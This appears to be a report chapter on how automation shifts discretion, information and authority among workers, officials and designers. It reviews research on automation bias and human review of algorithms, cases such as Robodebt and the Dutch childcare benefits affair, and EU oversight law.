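In the chemical plants and power stations that the Tavistock researchers studied, discretion stayed with the operator but shifted to a different part of the job. Trist describes such an operator as standing "outside the technology", where he needed perception and concepts more than strength or dexterity, and thinks he had in effect become the manager of a work system. But Trist was describing what the process required of operators, and a job can require good judgement without giving people the means to develop it.

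### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why an operator's job after automation might be worse than it looked. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate. They also expect him to watch the equipment and take over when it fails. He keeps the hardest parts of the job but loses the practice that the easier parts used to give him.

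Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a plant to a new setting. An experienced operator made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to the new level, whereas with a novice it swung above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a good operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. If the output starts to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his correction. He also takes over only when something has probably gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

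An operator who must suddenly take over from an automated system may have full authority and discretion, but he lacks the information he needs and has to guess. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which he has no time to do.

Suppose a plant has five crews and needs manual control ten times a year, so each crew takes over about twice a year. If engineers improve the automatic system until it fails only once a year, each crew takes over about once in five years and gets a tenth of the practice it had before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

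Bainbridge thought monitoring was also an unsuitable task for people. After about half an hour, they cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. The operator also cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install computers to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The operators may just have been bored, but she took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people.

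In her paper on the ironies of automation, Bainbridge argues from scattered studies, and much of the later evidence comes from aviation. Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, report well-documented losses of manual flying skill among pilots of highly automated aircraft, and regulators have recommended that pilots fly by hand for a certain amount of time. But the autopilot has also made flying safer, so the ironies are not an argument against automation in general. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

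Written procedures don't remove the need for judgement, because they cannot cover every fault and operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the specialists who design work around human limitations. They tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it.

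### Automating and informating

A computer that runs a process can also record it. In her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff distinguished two uses of computers. A company can *automate*, replacing people's work and judgement with the machine's, or *informate*, her word for turning activities into information that people can read and learn from. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, reports that many office workers found their jobs more mechanical after computers arrived, with less room for judgement, while others came to understand better what their company was doing and began to solve problems together.

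A till that calculates refunds automatically also records every return. If the clerk can read the record, she may notice that one model of kettle keeps coming back, but if only head office can read it, managers may use it to find out which clerk is slowest. Managers in British coal mines used the MINOS system in the second way.

According to a review in the Los Angeles Times (1988), Zuboff expected the pursuit of efficiency to lead most companies to involve employees in interpreting the data, which would blur the distinction between managers and manual workers. The Coal Board's response to the Durham results is a reason to doubt this prediction.

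A study by Bloom and colleagues (2014), which Parker and Grote summarise, suggests that technology's effect on discretion depends on the kind of technology. Firms with more information technology gave workers and local managers more autonomy, whereas firms with more communication technology, such as company intranets, tended to be more centralised. A plausible reason is that workers who can look up an answer have less need to ask for it, while easier communication helps head office make decisions itself. These are associations, though, and firms that already trusted their staff may have bought different systems.

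### From officials to software designers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and officials do not have time to investigate each one fully. Lipsky argued that the routines officials invent to cope with these limits effectively become public policy. He also thought nobody could eliminate their discretion completely.

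*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change in the Dutch department that awarded student grants. Its officials originally decided whether a student was gifted and poor enough, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. But a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education, and officials gave a woman less than a man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes.

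In the mid-1960s the department began using computers to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. To print a standard letter, officials had to sort cases into fixed categories, and they then needed to collect only the facts that determined a case's category. By the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. A person assessed a student's application only if the student formally objected. Later, students entered the data themselves.

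Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. They argue that discretion passed to the system designers, legal staff and software experts, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant before anyone could program them. For example, the designers of the student finance system based its algorithm for travel expenses on an interpretation of the rules that an administrative court later rejected.

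Officials used to decide each student's case, but the designer of an automated system chooses a rule for all students and never meets them. The power to make an exception for one person may therefore disappear instead of passing to the designer. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that under the automated system that followed, the law did not permit this and the organisation had no means of doing it.

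Their account applies to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed law. It works best where the law has an "if this, then that" form, which programmers can translate directly into code. Teachers, nurses and police officers on patrol mostly do a different kind of work.

### One benefit claim in three offices

Suppose a hotel cleaner applies for a rent supplement, which the law grants to people with a monthly income below €1,600. She usually earns €1,450, but last month she earned €1,750 because she covered for a sick colleague. The law does not specify which month counts.

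In a traditional office, she explains this to a caseworker. He calls the hotel, decides that the overtime was exceptional and approves the claim, subject to his superior's signature, though a colleague might have refused it.

In a screen-based office, a clerk hears the same explanation, but the form has only one box for income, labelled "last month". She enters €1,750 and the software proposes a refusal. She has the formal authority to reject it, but her manager expects her to choose a reason from a list that doesn't include overtime. She could also enter €1,450 without telling anyone.

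In a fully automated office, a cleaner submits her claim online. The software looks up her income for last month in a tax database and sends a refusal. No official sees the claim unless the cleaner objects.

| Office | Authority | Information about the overtime | Discretion over which income counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Caseworker, with a superior's signature | Caseworker | Caseworker |
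| Screen-based | Formally the clerk | Clerk, but not the software | Designers, and the clerk if she manipulates the entry |
| Fully automated | The agency and its minister | Only the claimant | Designers, before the claim existed |

In the first office, the caseworker has nearly everything he needs to settle the claim. In the last office, the people who chose the rule don't know about the overtime, the claimant who knows about it has no say in the decision, and the minister accountable for the decision probably knows about neither.

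Automation also changes the scale of a mistake. Suppose 3,000 claimants a year have an unusually good month. If half the caseworkers make allowances for this, about 1,500 claimants get the supplement, depending on which caseworker they meet. The software refuses all 3,000, which is more consistent. Designers who notice the problem can also correct it for everyone at once, whereas a manager would have to persuade each caseworker separately.

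But the designers may not find a rule that suits everyone. A three-month average would give the cleaner €1,550 and admit her. It would refuse a person who earned €2,700 in each of the first two months and then lost her job, because her average is €1,800. The designers could use whichever figure is lower and add further exceptions as they learn of more cases, but for that they would need reports from people who still talk to claimants.

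### What officials still decide

Officials in an automated agency often get the cases that the software cannot process. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that software made 77% of the initial decisions on Dutch child benefit in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest because the system had flagged possible fraud, or because the case had an international aspect and the database lacked information. In income tax, software decided about 90% of 11 million returns a year, which left roughly 1.1 million for officials.

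An official left with the difficult claims is in a similar position to Bainbridge's plant operator, who also kept the hard cases. But the official deals with such claims all day and gets plenty of practice, whereas the operator may wait years for an emergency. The official may instead lose her sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. She also has no say over which claims she sees, because the designers' fraud rules select them.

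Formal authority remains with ministers and senior managers, who, as Zouridis and colleagues point out, still have to approve any new application or link between databases. In practice, their control depends on understanding what they approve. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a separate group of developers thinks up improvements and proposes them to management, which gives the developers considerable influence over the options. In the child benefit and income tax systems, programmers had kept adding to old software for years, until even IT experts could barely trace the decision rules.

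An official who overturns a decision may not be able to correct it everywhere it is used. Dutch agencies pass their results to one another, and Zouridis and colleagues found that staff sometimes could not delete a withdrawn decision from the system. They could only attach a note that it was wrong. If the next agency's software reads the decision but not the note, the correction has no effect there.

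Some researchers have found that front-line staff keep discretion after decisions are automated. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study in which Dutch inspectors protected theirs by behaving strategically. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that freedom of choice survived in daily operations but had become hidden. The clerk who enters €1,450 has this hidden discretion, because the agency's records don't show that she made a choice.

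A literature review, *Digital discretion*, suggests that moving decisions to computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. The student grants fit this description. Automation ended the practice of giving women less money because an official thought they could sew, but officials also stopped telephoning students to ask about their studies.

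### Algorithmic management

Employers also automate decisions about their own workers. In *algorithmic management*, software takes over tasks such as hiring, scheduling, allocating work and rating performance. Parker and Grote report that workers often cannot influence the results. When a foreman gives someone the worst job two days in a row, the worker can complain to him and he can change the assignment.

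Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber can choose when to work, which is more discretion than most employees have. But researchers found that drivers had to accept requests without knowing the destination or fare, and that the company could deactivate those who cancelled unprofitable trips. When drivers tried to log off at a busy time, the app displayed a message urging them to stay. Drivers have discretion over their hours, but they have too little information to choose well between trips and risk losing their work if they refuse bad ones. Some drivers responded by gaming the system, much as miners once gave people at the surface their own explanations for delays.

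Low pay can also take away workers' discretion over their hours. Parker and Grote cite Lehdonvirta's 2018 comparison of online piecework platforms. On MobileWorks, an algorithm assigned the tasks, but workers had a good deal of freedom over when and how much they worked. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, pay was so low that people often had to work almost continuously to earn enough.

Algorithmic decisions may also fail when conditions change. Amar Bhidé argued in 2010 that banks had replaced loan officers' local judgements with statistical models that became inaccurate in volatile markets, and that this contributed to the financial crisis. His argument doesn't show that loan officers would have lent more wisely, since they also make mistakes and have prejudices. But it fits the sociotechnical view that local discretion is most valuable where cases vary in ways the planner did not expect.

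### One technology, several possible jobs

Parker and Grote conclude that technology has mixed effects on autonomy, partly because of managers' choices. The best evidence they cite is a 1990 study by Toby Wall and colleagues of computer-controlled manufacturing equipment. Under "specialist control", operators monitored the machines and called specialists when something went wrong. Under "operator control", they dealt with problems themselves. Operator control produced better performance and greater well-being, especially where problems were common, as one would expect if discretion helps by letting workers correct variances at their source. The study also compares two work designs for similar equipment, which few of the older field trials did.

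New technology has also widened some people's jobs. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, the technologists who operated them gained influence in one, while the radiologists remained central in the other. In another hospital, a surgical robot at first left the nurses with little to do but prepare instruments and clean up. Then a frustrated trainee surgeon asked a senior nurse to take over his task beside the patient so that he could work at the robot's console. The nurse became very good at it and pressed for more delegation. Nobody had planned this improvement, and the hospital could easily have missed it.

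Neither the scanner nor the robot made decisions on its own. An experiment on forecasting software comes closer to automated decision-making. People who could modify an algorithm's forecasts trusted it more, performed better and were more satisfied than people who could not. Even a little discretion over the output evidently changed how they used it. But leaving people a choice can also make things worse. Parker and Grote cite an experiment in which a design that gave humans no opportunity to intervene was safer than two that gave them the final say.

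Highly skilled workers are more likely to gain autonomy from work design, partly because they can bargain for it, while for low-paid workers "flexibility" often means being on call. Parker and Grote wrote before language models became common in offices. A clerk who can ask such a model to explain a regulation may be able to decide cases she used to refer to a supervisor. If her employer instead has the model draft every reply and measures how quickly she approves them, her job becomes screen-level again.

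In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) proposes that teams should decide whether and how an AI system's output enters their work, and should be able to interrupt part of the process without stopping all of it. These recommendations adapt an earlier list that Herrmann and colleagues checked against 306 problems in thirteen workplaces and other settings, only one of which involved AI. They are sensible extensions of sociotechnical principles, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

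The people who make these choices may not know they are designing jobs. Austrom and Ordowich (2018), in *Calvin Pava*, call systems analysts and software engineers the "de facto organization designers" of this century. Parker and Grote want organisations to consider work design when developing or buying a system, and to teach work design to others as well as the employees who will have to adapt.

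## Why do human reviewers often fail to correct automated decisions?

Many governments let software make or shape decisions about people, provided an official can review the result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that set such conditions. Green argues that they rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which nobody has shown people can do.

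Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes entirely by itself. An agency can satisfy that rule by having an official click "approve". Another fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" review without defining it, though they suggest that the official should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little experimental support for any of these approaches. People often override recommendations they should have accepted, and explaining a recommendation can make them trust it more even when it is wrong.

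Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they think it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks checking a prediction is harder than making one. Bainbridge had seen plant operators put in much the same position.

He also objects that requiring human review can make a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the score is only useful if it changes some sentences, so the court needed to decide whether it was good enough to do that. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion"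 when people criticised it.

These examples show institutions using human review as a defence, but not that they would have given up the algorithms without it. Green's claim about ability also covers people in very different situations, from volunteers in an online experiment to judges in court, and the results differ between them.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. Suppose a shop's returns desk has software that warns of fraud. The clerk makes an error of omission if the software misses a stolen receipt and she pays the refund because she saw no warning. She makes an error of commission if the software flags an honest customer and she refuses the refund despite good evidence that the claim is valid.

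Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people monitoring a simulated flight did better without an automated aid than with one that was very reliable but not perfect. Later studies found the bias in experts as well as novices, and training reduced it but did not remove it. Green also cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

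Recent experiments have found lower rates of automation bias than this history might suggest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted switching to incorrect advice as automation bias, and the rates in the two samples were 3.9% and 9.0%.

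In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, the rate of automation bias was about 7%. AI advice improved the pathologists' overall performance, but they were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though there were too few cases to rule out an effect. But it brought their answers closer to the AI's when the AI was wrong.

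These rates probably understate the problem for many officials. In both experiments, people formed their own view before they saw the advice, and Green reports that this order can improve decisions. An official who opens a file with "refuse" already on the screen may never form their own view. The identification experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it did not measure how often people miss problems because no warning appears.

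Some older experiments, however, may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, as they did in all four studies that found none.

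The effort needed to make a correction also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Unlike a reviewer's attitude, the extra work is part of the task's design. An employer that lets staff accept a suggestion with one click but makes them type a page to reject it can therefore cause what looks like a psychological weakness in its staff.

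### The Allegheny call workers

The best evidence that staff can correct an algorithm comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score for each report, from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

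A technical fault, discovered later, had fed wrong information into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label according to the corrected figures, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. The workers chose to investigate 66% of all the calls that did carry the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

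They did better when the fault had made a case look too safe. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because after the investigations social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high had little visible effect on the workers' choices except at the top of the scale. The workers may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about visiting a family unnecessarily.

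The workers could have reached a sound decision without noticing that a score was wrong, by giving more weight to the call they had heard and the original records they could read. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to this information was important, and so was the workers' experience of making the same decisions before the tool existed. New recruits who had always worked with a score might do worse.

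The workers had independent information and considerable discretion, and they could get a decision changed through a supervisor. The study can't show which of these mattered most, because every worker had the same arrangement. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. The study still deserves more weight than an experiment in which online workers guess about strangers, because it took place in a real workplace with trained staff and children at risk. It disproves the claim that people generally can't compensate for a faulty algorithm.

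### Judges who overrode the score

American judges have even more authority and discretion than the call workers, and they often use it to depart from risk scores. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail than if the judges had followed the recommendations. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

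De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, so reviewers with the authority to correct an algorithm can also use it to add a new bias.

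Some overrides that the researchers count as harmful may not be mistakes. A score may predict rearrest but omit other things a judge must consider, such as a threat to a particular witness. That could explain some of the extra detention, but it doesn't easily explain a consistent racial difference between defendants with the same score, unless the omitted facts also differ by race. Judges' incentives may matter too, because the public can blame a judge if someone he released commits a crime, but nobody can see whether a person he detained would have stayed out of trouble.

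A fairly good reviewer can still make decisions worse. Suppose she reviews 1,000 decisions, corrects 60% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly reverses 4% of the right ones.

| | Software wrong in 5% of cases | Software wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions she corrects | 30 | 120 |
| Right decisions she spoils | 38 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 58 | 112 |

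With the more accurate software, she makes more mistakes than she corrects because there are so many right decisions she can wrongly reverse. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects and *f* the share of right decisions she reverses, her review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. This condition treats every error as equally bad, but an agency might reasonably accept a few extra wrong approvals to prevent one wrongful imprisonment.

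The findings on judges and call workers therefore do not conflict. The call workers had useful information that the faulty scores lacked, whereas a judge who overrides a sound score because of prejudice or fear of criticism adds nothing useful, however much discretion he has.

### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government tried to recover overpaid benefits from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the method was neither accurate nor consistent with the law. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that employers reported to the tax office with what people had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the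 whole period.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly declares that she is earning nothing. The system divides her A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$500 in each, including those when she had no work, so she appears to owe money. By January 2017 the department had used this averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people who had gone through its online system.

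Previously, compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They looked for an explanation and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

The job of catching errors thus passed to the people accused of owing money. They knew roughly when they had worked, but some needed payslips from five years earlier, and the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Many had moved and never received the letter. They could dispute a debt, but they had no authority over the method that produced it.

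Some staff could see the error. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk. She objected that staff were being asked "to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Nobody with the power to change the scheme acted on her warnings, and The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017. The Goulburn Post reports that the royal commission later called her "absolutely correct" and said it was a shame that people like her were not listened to.

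Taylor noticed and understood the problem but could not stop it, so her case is not one of automation bias. She wrote before the online system began. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists a manual programme as the first version of the scheme, and staff working on it had to treat the tax data in the same way. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. That is fair with regard to scale, but the manual version shows that keeping people in the process would not have been enough if they had to follow the same rule.

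The ministers and senior officials who could have stopped the scheme had both information and time. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that legislation would be needed. Within two weeks, officials had written in a proposal for Cabinet that legislation would not be needed. By January 2017 the press was full of reports of mistaken debts, but the government kept relying on averaging alone for almost three more years. In August 2018 outside solicitors advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, and the department never had the draft finalised.

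Outside reviewers each lacked some of the authority or information they needed. Members of an administrative tribunal could cancel a debt, and several did so because averaging did not prove it. The department complied in those cases but carried on with the others, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme, but he relied on the departments for information. They first gave him a favourable legal opinion without the 2014 warning, and when he pressed for the warning, they used a false account to explain it away.

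The government changed its position only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. It eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Robodebt is strong evidence that a person who sees an error needs authority to correct it. It also shows that having both authority and information is not always enough, because several people with authority had been told about the problem and continued anyway.

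### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. Parents who had made a small mistake, or could not document part of their costs, often had to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros over several years. A parliamentary committee described this in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the next month.

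A risk model helped to select which parents' claims officials examined, and for several years one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that officials received no information about why the model had given a claim a high score. An official might therefore notice that a receipt was missing from a parent's file without knowing that the parent's nationality had contributed to the file's selection.

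The all-or-nothing rule was easier to see, since officials knew when they were demanding €10,000 over a minor discrepancy. But they believed the law required it, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in a memo that the agency had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

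Senior officials and ministers had the authority to change how the administration treated parents, and they had more than two years after the memo to do so. Parliament could have changed the law at any time. The committee blamed all of them, as well as the courts. A better review of the risk model might have spared some families from selection, but it would not have helped a family selected for a good reason and then ruined over a trivial mistake, so the affair is only partly a failure to oversee software.

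### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest the machine can take the blame although he had little control over the failure, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, after which many people blamed the operators.

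Green describes a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief and the suppliers had decided that detectives should work with the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

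The Detroit officers bear some responsibility, since they could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. But if a department gives its detectives such a tool, some will eventually trust a match they should have doubted, and disciplining one detective does not make the next match more reliable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency.

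Senior officials are sometimes blamed instead of the lowest-ranking person involved. After Robodebt, an inquiry into public servants' conduct found that two former department heads had breached their code of conduct. According to The New Daily (2024), one of them, Kathryn Campbell, committed 12 breaches, including failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers' complaints and creating a culture that kept people from scrutinising the scheme. Establishing who knew what had first required a royal commission with the power to obtain internal documents. Most errors by automated systems are never investigated this closely, and without such an investigation, the person named on the decision may be the only one anyone can identify.

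The prospect of blame can also change how people review decisions. An official who follows the software can say she followed procedure if the result is bad, but if she overrides it, a bad result is her mistake alone. A cautious official may therefore accept a recommendation she believes is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that being accountable to others reduces automation bias, so reviewers should keep some responsibility. It matters whether they have to answer equally for errors they let through and errors they introduce.

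### Inattention or missing means?

An agency usually cannot tell from its records why an official accepted a wrong decision. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 decisions and overrides 20. She may have caught every mistake if the software made 20, but she missed at least 80 if it made 100. Some of the guidance that Green examined treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the decisions, but in both cases she agreed with the software 98% of the time.

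It is also unclear why the reviewer did not correct the 80 mistakes. She may have stopped paying attention or had no access to the original file. She may also have seen the mistakes but needed a manager's approval to correct them, or feared what would happen if she objected too often.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, have self-control, and want to do the job properly. The first two conditions are close to what sociotechnical theorists call authority and information. The other two sound like personal qualities, but an exhausting or pointless job can weaken them.

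In an exercise, Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check whether an AI system had correctly marked 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They mainly ran out of time, but someone who later counted the errors they had missed might conclude that they were careless.

Laboratory experiments are best at detecting failures of individual attention. Participants can usually change an answer without asking anyone, and they don't risk their jobs by disagreeing with the computer. When some of them still follow bad advice, a lack of authority or job protection cannot be the reason. But because the experiments leave out these constraints, they can't show how often such obstacles stop officials from correcting errors at work.

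Official inquiries have the opposite weakness. Taylor's emails prove that she noticed the error and that her warning had no effect, so they are good evidence that she lacked authority. But an official who noticed nothing would have left no such emails. Inquiries also examine disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often reviewers fail in ordinary agencies.

To separate the causes, researchers could place known errors among the cases that officials review, and change one condition at a time.

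| Suspected cause | What the researchers would change |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Officials record their own decision before they see the software's |
| Missing information | Officials can open the original file |
| Too little time | Each official reviews half as many cases |
| Missing authority | An override takes effect without a manager's approval |
| Missing protection | Managers agree in advance not to penalise overrides made in good faith |

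If officials caught many more errors once they could open the file, missing information was probably part of the problem. Some changes would work only in combination, since extra time is little use to an official who has nothing else to read, so the researchers would have to test changes both separately and together. They would also have to count how many correct decisions the officials reversed, or they might mistake a greater tendency to object for better judgement.

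De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomised trial of wrong scores in real child-welfare cases would be unethical. Researchers could use closed cases instead, but the officials would know that no child was at risk and might pay less attention than usual.

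## How should the job of overseeing an automated decision system be designed?

European Union law already specifies part of the oversight job. The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring and managing workers, assessing credit, and assisting police, border guards and courts. It places duties on the *provider*, which develops a system, and on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

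The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe stop. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room to argue about how far they extend. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule might prevent a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit, but EU or national law can waive it for the police.

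The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers must also monitor the system, and must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers deployers as well as providers. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), it gives the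 EU time to publish technical standards.

The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A private employer that installs recruitment software in 2026 and does not change it may therefore never have any duties to its reviewers under Article 26.

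The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Employers must take measures that help staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

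The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The bureau argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

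The court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. The bureau knew how it had calculated the score but claimed it had made no decision, while a lender in this position makes the decision but usually cannot explain the score. In the terms of sociotechnical theory, authority and information were in different organisations.

The case concerned two companies, so it does not settle how courts will treat a reviewer and software within the same agency. But the ruling makes it risky for an agency to rely on a reviewer who nearly always follows the score because she has no time to do otherwise.

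### What the law leaves to the employer

The AI Act covers overseers' information, authority, competence and training. It does not set a caseload, though a court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time. It also does not specify which cases overseers should see, whether they learn how their decisions turned out, or who must respond when they repeatedly report the same fault. They have no specific protection if a manager dislikes how often they override the software. *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

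That freedom is reasonable because no single caseload would suit both a radiologist and a recruiter. But an employer could meet every explicit requirement and still create an impossible job. If a trained reviewer has a working override button but no time to read a file, she cannot sensibly decide whether to override the system's decision.

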